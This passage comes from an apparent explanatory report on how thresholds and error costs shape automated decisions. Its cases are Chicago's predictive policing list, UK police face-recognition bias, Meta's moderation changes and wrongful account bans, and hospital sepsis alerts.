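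Such a low probability could still justify an action that takes little effort and does no harm. If a visit had a good chance of saving the one person in 142 who would otherwise die, it might be worth bothering the other 141. But if visits save nobody, even a high score doesn't justify them.

### What police did with the list

District commanders received almost no guidance. In seven of the 22 districts, they sent officers to find the people on the list, usually at home. In ten, they told officers to make contact if they noticed someone on it, and in the other five they did both. In one district, the commander or a deputy visited people with a representative of a non-profit group that coordinates services for former offenders.

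More than two-thirds of the presentations that the researchers observed at the department's performance meetings never mentioned the list. The model had picked out the people on it as likely victims, but when senior officers gave advice about them, it included finding ways to detain them for longer instead of arresting them for minor offenses.

The department would not choose people for the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues built a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim but weren't on the list. Some had scores as high as those of listed people. The researchers weighted this group to match the listed people on age, sex, race, arrests and earlier contact with police. The weighting left the equivalent of 273 people, and the researchers adjusted for the remaining differences in risk score and links.

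| Outcome in the following year | Likelihood for listed people, relative to the comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |
| Arrest for a murder | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| Any of these | 1.18 | 0.58 |

The list had no detectable effect on whether people became victims. With only three deaths among the listed people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on murders. After the list came out, homicides across the city fell by about four a month, but the researchers found similar falls when they tested false release dates up to six months earlier, so the decline had begun before the list existed.

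The result for shooting arrests is also fragile, because it depends on nine people from the list and five from the matched group. A correction for testing five outcomes would leave it just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

People on the list were 39% more likely than the comparison group to have some recorded interaction with police, but this extra contact explained almost none of the difference in shooting arrests. The department's explanation to the researchers was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting.

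Saunders and colleagues think this is more likely than the alternative, that the program provoked more shootings. They suggest it may have improved justice by identifying more offenders. But they counted arrests, not convictions, so the result can't show how many of the nine were the right suspects. If officers look for suspects on a list, an innocent person on it is also more likely to be arrested than an innocent person who isn't.

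### The inspector general's findings

By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The department now scored everyone it had arrested in the previous four years, whether or not they had a history of violence. Crime victims with no arrest record got no score, so the list could include someone arrested for a minor driving offense but omit someone who had been shot. In the year Saunders and colleagues studied, 85 of the city's 405 homicide victims had no criminal record, so a list drawn from arrests could not have included them.

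The later models used a person's age at latest arrest, arrests for violence and weapons, and history as a victim of shootings or assaults. They counted an arrest even if prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted the person. The department left the scores unchanged from August 2016 until January 2019, so the scores did not reflect anything that happened in those years, including a person staying out of trouble.

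All sworn officers could see the scores, and some misunderstood them. One district commander estimated that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but 16.3% were listed as confirmed members in the department's records. Scores began to appear in arrest reports in 2015, and the sheriff's office and prosecutors received some of them too. Police also used the scores to choose people for targeted busts, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*.

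A high score could also lead to a "custom notification", in which police and outreach workers warned people about their risk and offered them social services. Under the department's rules, people who had received one could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. The harm from a wrong prediction therefore depended partly on how the department used the score.

The Illinois researchers reported that a later version performed much better, with 29% of the 400 highest scorers becoming involved in gun violence within 18 months. But the Chicago Office of Inspector General points out that nobody independently evaluated versions two to five. No published figures compare mistakes or their harm at different score levels, so we can't tell from the Chicago case whether a stricter cut-off would have raised harm per action. In the pilot, police acted on the model's top scores without any measurable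 benefit to the people the pilot was meant to protect.

The department shut the models down on November 1, 2019. Custom notifications continued for people police identified in other ways, and the department said it might develop similar programs. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It still allows tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts.

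### How patrols produce the records that confirm a prediction

Arrests were both an input to Chicago's later models and a possible result of a high score. If officers search the list for suspects and arrest someone on it for a shooting, the arrest can raise that person's next score. It can also make the original score look correct if the developers count an arrest as involvement in violence.

Researchers have studied this kind of feedback mainly in software that predicts where crime will happen. Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested one such program, PredPol, and found that it marked predominantly Black neighborhoods as crime hotspots, according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019). Police who follow the predictions make more arrests there, and those arrests become training data for the next round of predictions.

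*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove why such a system can keep sending police to the same neighborhoods whatever the true crime rate. In a simplified example, two neighborhoods have the same amount of crime, and a patrol finds one crime a day in whichever it visits. Because past patrols were uneven, police records contain 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. Each day, the department sends its patrol to the neighborhood with more recorded crime.

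After 100 days, the records contain 160 crimes in the first neighborhood and still 40 in the second, so the first neighborhood's share has risen from 60% to 80%. Every patrol found a crime where the system predicted one, so the error rate is zero. The result would be the same even if a patrol in the second neighborhood would have found two crimes a day, because no patrol ever goes there. This is a form of the selective labels problem in which the missing outcomes also distort the next prediction.

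Ensign and colleagues found that crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but don't remove it. If residents of each neighborhood also report one crime a day, the records after 100 days contain 260 crimes in the first neighborhood and 140 in the second. The first neighborhood's share is then 65% and rises towards two-thirds, although its true share is half.

Ensign and colleagues also showed that changing the data fed into such a system can stop the loop and let the system learn the true crime rates. In the example, the department could divide the crimes that patrols find in each neighborhood by the number of patrols it sends there. This would show that the two neighborhoods have equal crime rates, but only if each received some patrols.

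These models deal with places, and nobody has measured the same loop in Chicago's scores for people. In the 2013 pilot, listed people were not significantly more likely than the comparison group to be arrested overall, so the feedback there may have been weak. The feedback could have been stronger in later versions of the list, which more officers used and which counted several kinds of arrest directly.

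### What a face-match score means

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a security camera still, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Software lists the most similar photographs and an operator checks them, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

A match score measures how alike two pictures are, but the probability that they show the same person also depends on how many photographs the software searched and whether the suspect is among them. Suppose a photograph of the wrong person scores above the match threshold once in every 10 million comparisons. A search of 1 million photographs would then return 0.1 false matches on average, and a search of 19 million would return 1.9.

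If the suspect is in the database and the software finds the right photograph, about 91% of possible matches are correct with the smaller database and 34% with the larger one. If the suspect isn't in the database, every possible match is wrong, however high its score. Police therefore need a higher threshold to get the same reliability from a larger database.

The British database also contains photographs that the police should have deleted. Computer Weekly reports that an official review concluded it held "hundreds of thousands" of illegally retained custody photographs, and that a former biometrics commissioner estimated in 2023 that there were probably several million. At the error rate in the example, 3 million such photographs would add an average of 0.3 lookalikes to each search.

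Past arrest patterns could also affect who becomes a suspect, even if the software compared every pair of faces equally well. If police arrest members of one group more often, the database will contain more photographs of that group, and a search for one of its members will tend to find more lookalikes.

### Unequal errors at the same threshold

The National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, tested the software for the government. At the threshold police used, the software returned the right person in more than 99% of searches where that person was in the database, according to the *Summary* (2025) by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The Home Office also acknowledged that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to return wrong people from some demographic groups.

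The laboratory measured the false positive identification rate, which is how often a search returns a match when the person isn't in the database. The technology news site DIGIT reports that this rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that, at some settings, Black women received false matches almost 100 times as often as white women. An earlier review by the laboratory had also found more wrong matches for women in general and for people aged 40 and under.

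Rates this far apart mean that a possible match is much less reliable for some groups than for others. If police searched for 1,000 Black suspects and 1,000 white suspects, with 10% of each group in the database, the software would find the right person in about 99 searches for each group. It would also return only wrong people in about 50 searches for Black suspects and in fewer than one for white suspects. Among searches that produced a match, about a third of those for Black suspects would therefore return only wrong people, compared with less than 1% of those for white suspects.

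Raising the face-matching threshold significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, according to police documents. In the CelebA test, by contrast, a higher threshold lowered accuracy for blond men.

### Why police chiefs reversed the higher threshold

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces carry out about 25,000 searches a month, so at that volume the number of searches with a possible match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

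The value of the lost leads depends on how many were right. If the laboratory's false-match rates applied to real searches, most of the searches that lost their matches would have been for people who were in the database. But real searches may produce more wrong matches if their pictures are worse than the laboratory's, and the laboratory's rates may come from a different threshold. The figures that Wilding and Boffey obtained don't separate right matches from wrong ones.

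Even a fairly low success rate could justify keeping the leads. If one in ten of the lost leads was right, giving them up was worthwhile only if a wrong lead did more than a ninth as much harm as a right one did good. A wrong lead might do less harm than that when a trained operator dismisses the face in a minute, but it could easily do more if police question or arrest the wrong person.

Forces said in November 2025 that they knew of no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of this database. Nobody knows how many people they questioned after a wrong match. In a separate case involving live cameras, Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says London police detained him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of police face recognition in London, argues that wrong matches also waste police time. He doubts that a court would accept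 convenience as a reason to tolerate the bias.

The reported reduction in bias is also ambiguous, because a higher threshold can shrink the difference between two groups' false match rates while increasing their ratio. Suppose that when the person searched for is not in the database, the highest similarity score follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in one group and 0.5 in another. Per million such searches, a threshold of 3 produces about 1,350 false matches in the first group and 6,210 in the second. A threshold of 4 produces about 32 and 233. The difference falls from about 4,860 to about 200, but the ratio rises from 4.6 to 7.3.

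For people the software would wrongly match, the fall in numbers matters more than the rise in the ratio. The case is therefore good evidence that a stricter threshold can reduce harm to the group with the most errors. It doesn't show whether harm per possible match fell, because we would also need to know which matches were wrong and what police did next.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, heard about the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold was in use after the reversal.

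### Do human checks catch the wrong matches?

The Home Office defended the software by pointing out that it never makes a decision by itself. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then reviews any match and looks for other evidence. Police are supposed to treat a match as a lead to investigate, not as evidence of guilt.

When an operator catches a false match, little is lost beyond staff time. But the software chooses its candidates from millions of photographs because they look like the suspect, so its wrong answers are likely to be hard for people to spot too. An operator who rejects most random strangers could still accept some of these lookalikes.

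The Home Office asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to examine how forces used the system, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. Some investigators didn't know that matches were intelligence rather than evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some didn't always make enough further inquiries before acting, and in a few cases they relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or contained several faces.

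These findings weaken the claim that human checks make the threshold unimportant, though they don't include the share of wrong matches that passed those checks. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 31, 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. The share was 56% before the 2024 change, but the two figures may not cover the same kinds of searches.

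Pressure to search more often could increase the number of mistakes. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 the same inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to check available images against the database before closing any investigation. This could solve more crimes. But if the additional searches involve poorer pictures or more suspects who aren't in the database, a smaller share of the matches will be right at the same threshold.

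The Home Office announced in December 2025 that it had bought a replacement algorithm. In independent tests, the new software had settings at which its performance did not differ significantly between demographic groups, and operational tests were due in early 2026. The inspectors still reported bias in November, although they may have examined searches that used the old software. Since accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the algorithm, police could again have to choose between equal treatment and more leads if they wanted to use the replacement at a lower threshold.

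The government now plans a law on police use of face recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. That body would need records of each search, the threshold, the human decision and the outcome to measure how often the software leads police to the wrong person. According to CaraComp, the inspectors found that police did not always record their searches, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why.

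## Content moderation: Meta's higher removal thresholds and wrongful account bans

British police chiefs gave up their higher threshold after a month because it produced fewer leads. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, raised the thresholds of its automated moderation systems in 2025 and said beforehand that it would miss more violations as a result. Its figures suggest that it now removes fewer posts by mistake. But tens of thousands of people have complained that Meta wrongly banned their accounts, often for alleged child sexual exploitation, and Meta gives such cases no extra weight in its published counts of mistakes.

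### What Meta changed in January 2025

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company's filters, which had scanned for every kind of violation, would focus on illegal content and severe violations. Meta would act on lesser ones only after someone reported them. It would also require "much higher confidence" before its filters removed anything. Zuckerberg said the tradeoff was that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but make fewer mistakes.

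Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been wrong, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). The estimate excludes its actions against large spam attacks.

Meta made several changes at once. It audited its automated systems and switched off the error-prone ones while it worked on them. It gave other systems more information, raised thresholds, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. Meta estimates that mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the fall at more than 75% "on a weekly basis".

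Part of that fall may reflect fewer removals. According to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, removals fell by as much as 50% in early 2025. If 150 of 1,000 removed posts are harmless, halving removals at the same error rate reduces the number of mistakes to 75.

Precision, Meta's term for the share of removals that are correct, is therefore a better test of whether the company's judgment improved. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide figures, more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. In the first half of 2026 they were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). If the December 2024 estimate is comparable, precision was between 80% and 90% then, so it has probably improved, but by much less than the fall in American mistakes might suggest.

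Meta still wrongly removed about 36.5 million items from Facebook and 16.2 million from Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Together, that is more than half a million a day. Meta acknowledges in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals in the following quarter.

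### More violent content

Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating content. Prevalence changed little for most kinds of violation in early 2025. For bullying and harassment on Facebook, it rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in such posts in March. It rose much more for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
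|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mainly changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled, but the change in labeling makes the early and late figures hard to compare. The clearest evidence of a tradeoff comes from the second quarter of 2025, when Meta attributed an increase in violent content to its efforts to reduce mistakes. It then took further steps to limit the increase.

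Better detection can reduce missed violations without a lower removal threshold. In the first half of 2026, Meta used large language models to find adult nudity on Facebook that its other systems had missed. The prevalence of adult nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, while Meta reported overall precision of about 91%.

### Accounts banned for child sexual exploitation

While Meta was reporting fewer mistakes, more than 500 people contacted the BBC about bans they considered wrong. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes several of them, including a former teacher from London whom the BBC calls Ryan. Instagram banned him in May 2025 for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. He spent a month appealing and feared that the police would come to his door. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the ban. Instagram restored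 the account and apologized in late July, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case.

Extra layers of review are supposed to prevent such mistakes, but in Ryan's case the human reviewer apparently repeated the original mistake. Some bans that involved no such accusation also did serious harm. A man with advanced lung cancer lost access to his patient support groups for 12 days after Facebook banned him under its cybersecurity rules.

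Meta acknowledged in June 2025 that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups, but it denied a wider problem. It told the Guardian that wrongful suspensions had not increased, according to Slashdot's *What Made Meta Suddenly Ban Tens of Thousands of Accounts?* Complaints continued into 2026. Boston 25 News' *Back in Business* reports that dozens more users contacted the station about false accusations of child exploitation, and that the Massachusetts attorney general's office confirmed a rise in complaints about lockouts.

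The New York Times documented more cases in July 2026. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) recounts the case of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material, but hackers had taken control of them. If the hackers posted such material, the system may have classified it correctly even though Meta punished the wrong person. Measuring whether posts broke the rules would miss this kind of mistake.

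A Meta spokesman replied that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. Even if both claims are true, making 13% fewer mistakes could still mean more of the most serious wrongful bans. The comparison is also with human staff, so it doesn't show how much better the new tools are than the older ones.

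### Severe harm from both kinds of error

Missing a real case can be worse than banning an innocent person. In July 2026, a BBC investigation found that Instagram had shown a test account in India paid ads linked to child sexual abuse material (Kanchwala, *No System Perfect, Our Review Process May Not Detect All Policy Violations*). The Indian government ordered Instagram to disable such ads. Meta responded that it had automatically removed more than 4 million suspicious accounts worldwide in the previous year (*Meta Removes Child Abuse Ads After Government Notice*, 2026).

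High stakes on both sides don't necessarily call for a high threshold. If a wrongful ban does 100 units of harm and a correct one does 100 units of good, the best threshold is 0.5, the same as if both figures were 1. But inaccurate probabilities do much more harm when the stakes are higher. If only 40% of the accounts that score 0.6 are guilty, each ban at that score does 20 units of net harm on average, instead of 0.2.

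Meta may have set a low threshold for child exploitation to avoid missing abusers. In that case, a stricter threshold would have spared some of the people it wrongly banned. Alternatively, its systems may have been highly confident that those people had broken its rules. Meta hasn't published the confidence scores or thresholds behind these bans, so the cases show how much harm a mistake can do but do not prove that harm concentrates among the most confident predictions.

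Meta banned, for example, the owner of a gymnastics business for young children, according to ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*. Such a business probably posts many pictures of children, which might raise a model's score, and a false accusation of child exploitation would be especially damaging to it. But journalists are more likely to hear from people who have a lot to lose. Boston 25 News also found that Meta had twice locked out an artist who sells quilting patterns, which have no obvious connection with children.

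### A count that treats every mistake alike

Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains how the company estimates its number of wrong removals. For each type of violation, such as spam or incitement to violence, Meta multiplies the number of removals by the estimated share that were wrong, then adds up the results. A wrongly removed joke and a family photograph wrongly removed as child abuse material each count as one mistake. The definition covers items of content and doesn't mention accounts, so a wrongful ban may not add to the total, even if someone loses ten years of photographs and a business.

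The precision estimates behind this count come from samples of removed content, which reviewers check whether or not anyone has appealed (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). This largely avoids the selective labels problem, because Meta doesn't depend on users to discover its mistakes. Sometimes two people check an item, and if they disagree, a third decides.

However, when a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next broader category that has enough. Suppose it removes 1,000 items under a rare but serious rule and 300 of those removals are wrong. If the broader category has an error rate of 8%, Meta will count 80 mistakes instead of 300.

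The total number of mistakes could halve while the most serious ones increase. Suppose, in an invented example, that a platform stops searching for minor violations, raises its threshold for removing posts and looks harder for child exploitation. Suppose also that wrongly removing a post does 1 unit of harm and wrongly banning an account does 100.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 100,000, with 10,000 mistakes | 60,000, with 4,800 mistakes |
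| Accounts banned for child exploitation | 1,000, with 100 mistakes | 2,500, with 250 mistakes |
| Total mistakes | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Error rate | 10% | 8.1% |
| Total harm from mistakes | 20,000 | 29,800 |
| Harm per action | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Mistakes now do 49% more harm in total, even though the platform makes half as many and is more accurate overall. Neither kind of decision has become less accurate, since 10% of bans are wrong both before and after the change. Harm rises because the platform bans more accounts, which a higher threshold alone would not cause. With these numbers, harm rises whenever a wrongful ban is more than about 35 times as bad as a wrongly removed post.

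The new policy could still be worthwhile, because correct bans rise from 900 to 2,250. If each of the 1,350 additional correct bans does more than about 11 units of good, they outweigh the harm from the 150 additional wrongful ones. Judging this requires separate figures for each kind of mistake and some estimate of how much harm each kind does, as in the cost-weighted measures of calibration discussed later.

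### What successful appeals suggest

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish figures on complaints, which allow a rough comparison between kinds of violation. The figures below come from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) and cover the EU in the first half of 2025.

| Reason for removal | Items removed | Items restored after a complaint | Restored, as a share of complaints | Restored, as a share of removals |
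|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 170,480 | 13,940 | 46% | 8.2% |
| Bullying and harassment | 851,416 | 28,834 | 21% | 3.4% |
| Hateful conduct | 1,443,511 | 34,975 | 16% | 2.4% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 1,702,347 | 215,448 | 59% | 12.7% |
| All removals | 14,311,501 | 559,393 | 37% | 3.9% |

Meta restored items removed for child exploitation more than twice as often as items removed for bullying or hateful conduct. Complaints equaled 15% to 18% of removals in all three categories, so a greater willingness to appeal explains little of the difference. We would expect this difference if mistakes were more common for more serious accusations. But Meta restored items removed for adult nudity even more often, so severity is not the only factor.

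These are imperfect measures of error. Some complaints and restorations concern earlier removals, and Meta points out that some restored items weren't removed by mistake and some mistaken removals are never reversed. The child exploitation category also includes nudity, so some of the restored items may have been innocent family pictures. The table covers removed posts, not banned accounts.

The report lists 43.7 million Instagram account terminations in the EU, 92% of them automated. Users complained about 11.9 million of these terminations, and Meta restored 4.6 million accounts. The report doesn't give a separate figure for accounts Meta terminated over child exploitation.

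Some automated detection of child abuse material appears to be very accurate. Matching software only has to recognize copies of known abuse images and videos. Meta's *EU CSAM Derogation Report* (2025) says the company acted on about 1.5 million matched items and later restored about 1,800, or 0.12%. That figure includes only mistakes that Meta acknowledged. Users appealed about 76,900 of the matches, and Meta rejected nearly 98% of those appeals. Judging whether a new photograph is exploitative is harder, and wrongful bans may come mainly from systems that attempt it.

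Averages also hide differences between languages. On Instagram, Meta later restored 6.1% of the Spanish-language items its automated systems had acted on and 22.1% of the Danish ones.

An outside body could in principle provide a more independent check. EU users can take disputes to the Appeals Centre, but its *Transparency Report* (2026) criticizes platforms for often failing to send it the disputed content. In those cases the Appeals Centre decides for the user by default, without establishing whether the platform was right, so these decisions can't be used to calculate an error rate.

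### The Oversight Board's review of account bans

In June 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, ruled on a permanent account ban for the first time. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (Oversight Board, 2026) upheld Meta's ban of an Instagram user who had twice posted a female journalist's picture with a bullseye over her face. Meta had missed both threats and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The case was separate from the disputed child exploitation bans.

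The case nevertheless drew more than 750 public comments, many from people who said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation content. Some described appeals that Meta rejected within moments. The board called these reports anecdotal, but noted that many seemed to involve what it calls "one and done" rules, under which a single violation leads to a permanent ban.

On Instagram, Meta has few penalties between a warning and a permanent ban. It can stop an account from broadcasting live, but it doesn't temporarily suspend accounts for breaking its rules. The board suggested that a long but temporary suspension may be more proportionate for some serious violations.

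Temporary penalties could also ease the conflict between acting quickly and avoiding wrongful bans. Suppose a one-day suspension followed by a careful human review does 90 units of good when the suspicion is right and 5 units of harm when it is wrong. Suspending the account then does more good than harm on average if the probability of abuse is above 5/95, or about 5%, compared with 50% for the permanent ban in the earlier example. Meta could suspend more suspected abusers while permanently banning fewer innocent people, provided that the reviewers were accurate and had time for the additional cases.

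The board also argued that an appeal is not effective if the same automated process reviews the decision again. It wants companies to prioritize human review in borderline cases, especially where one violation leads to a ban. However, a very confident mistake by the model may not look borderline, so a company that used the model's confidence to choose cases for human review could miss it.

The board asked platforms to publish the number of accounts they disable under each "one and done" rule. This would show how many people Meta bans for child exploitation. But the list of figures it requested doesn't include reversed bans, so a company could publish all of them without revealing its error rate. Because the ruling was a pilot, the board offered these ideas as principles rather than formal recommendations.

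### Testing confidence in automated moderation

Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested moderation confidence more directly, using public data, in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. They studied two models, Jev and Laya, that read a post and choose from a list of possible decisions, with a confidence score for each choice. They compared accuracy on all decisions with accuracy on decisions with a confidence of at least 0.8.

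| Model and task | Accuracy on all decisions | Share with confidence of at least 0.8 | Accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, safe or unsafe Bluesky posts | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| Jev, offensive tweets | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| Jev, rules of many Reddit communities | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% |
| Jev, Facebook's hate speech policies | 51.0% | 35.5% | 75.8% |
| Laya, safe or unsafe Bluesky posts | 66.0% | 19.2% | 63.4% |
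| Laya, Facebook's hate speech policies | 22.0% | 5.2% | 27.9% |

A stricter threshold made Jev more accurate on every task, which supports Meta's reason for raising its own, but it slightly lowered Laya's accuracy on the Bluesky posts. Jev was also overconfident on some tasks. When it was at least 80% confident in a decision about Reddit rules, it was right only 67.6% of the time, although a decision counted as right only if Jev identified the exact rule or correctly found no violation.

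Giving Jev similar past decisions made its confidence more reliable. In a separate test on six large Reddit communities, its average confidence was 12.2 points higher than its accuracy with only the written rules, and 5.4 points higher when five earlier decisions about similar comments were added. Mazzoni and Failla acknowledge that past decisions can contain mistakes and biases.

Mazzoni and Failla's accuracy figures, like Meta's count, give every mistake equal weight. On the 3,689 Bluesky posts, the threshold reduced Jev's mistakes from about 491 to about 151. Those 151 included both safe posts it called unsafe and unsafe posts it called safe, but the figures for confident decisions don't give separate totals. Mazzoni and Failla recommend that platforms evaluate confidence together with appeal results and a separate weight for each kind of error.

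## Medical triage: sepsis alerts, mammogram rule-outs and emergency advice

A correct hospital alert may not help if a doctor is already treating the patient. A missed infection or tumor can be fatal, while a false alert may take a few minutes of a nurse's time.

### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment can save lives, so hundreds of US hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, a maker of health-record software, to alert staff to patients at risk. The original version gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 20 minutes. Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

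When researchers externally validated the model at Michigan in a study published in 2021, its scores often passed the alert threshold only after staff had given antibiotics or measured lactate, a blood test they use when they suspect sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's apparent accuracy came from these late scores. The study covered 77,582 stays at the same hospital, and patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of them (4.9%).

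Their main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5. For each stay, they used the highest score the patient had received by a given point.

| Scores included | AUROC | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
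| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any sign that clinicians suspected it | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture counted as signs that staff suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Of the alerts issued before any such order, 5% were right, about the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis. An alert at that stage therefore gave staff almost no new information.

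One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score. Early scores are also based on less data. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so the lack of early data probably explains much, but not all, of the drop.

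A doctor who orders a lactate test may still be undecided about sepsis, so an alert soon afterwards could help. But the AUROC was only 0.55 even when Kamran and colleagues included every score up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids.

An alert about a patient who is already receiving treatment has a benefit b close to zero in the formula for when to act. It still takes up staff time, and many such alerts may make staff ignore the useful ones. False alerts can also lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

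A higher threshold could make this worse. In a hypothetical example, a low threshold produces 1,000 alerts. Of these, 100 are right, including 40 for patients whose sepsis nobody has noticed. A higher threshold produces 300 alerts, of which 60 are right but only 6 are for unnoticed cases, because the highest scores go to patients already on antibiotics. The share of alerts that are right doubles from 10% to 20%, but staff now handle 50 alerts for each unnoticed case instead of 25. Kamran and colleagues tested a single threshold, so their results don't show whether this happened at Michigan.

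### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that addressed several criticisms of the first. Hospitals can adjust it using their own patients' records. The company reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the original.

Independent results agree with Epic's figures. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version on the same visits. When they used only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so the original's near-chance result doesn't apply to it.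 For the cases it caught, the new version typically passed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed suspicion, depending on the health system.

False alerts remain common. Wong and colleagues set the threshold in each health system to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and between 13% and 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient can pass the threshold many times. If every high score triggered an alert, staff would deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the total, but the remaining alerts would be no more accurate.

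The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases or produce many more false alerts.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated a new sepsis model in two ways across 31,951 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score and 0.62 when they treated every score as a separate prediction. The share of alerts that were right was 14.5% by the first method and 4% by the second. The first method suits a hospital that puts a patient on a watch list after one alert, and the second suits a hospital where staff must respond to every alert.

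Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can therefore appear correct partly because it prompted a doctor to do both. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the new model was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, and the model can't score them reliably. The researchers also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

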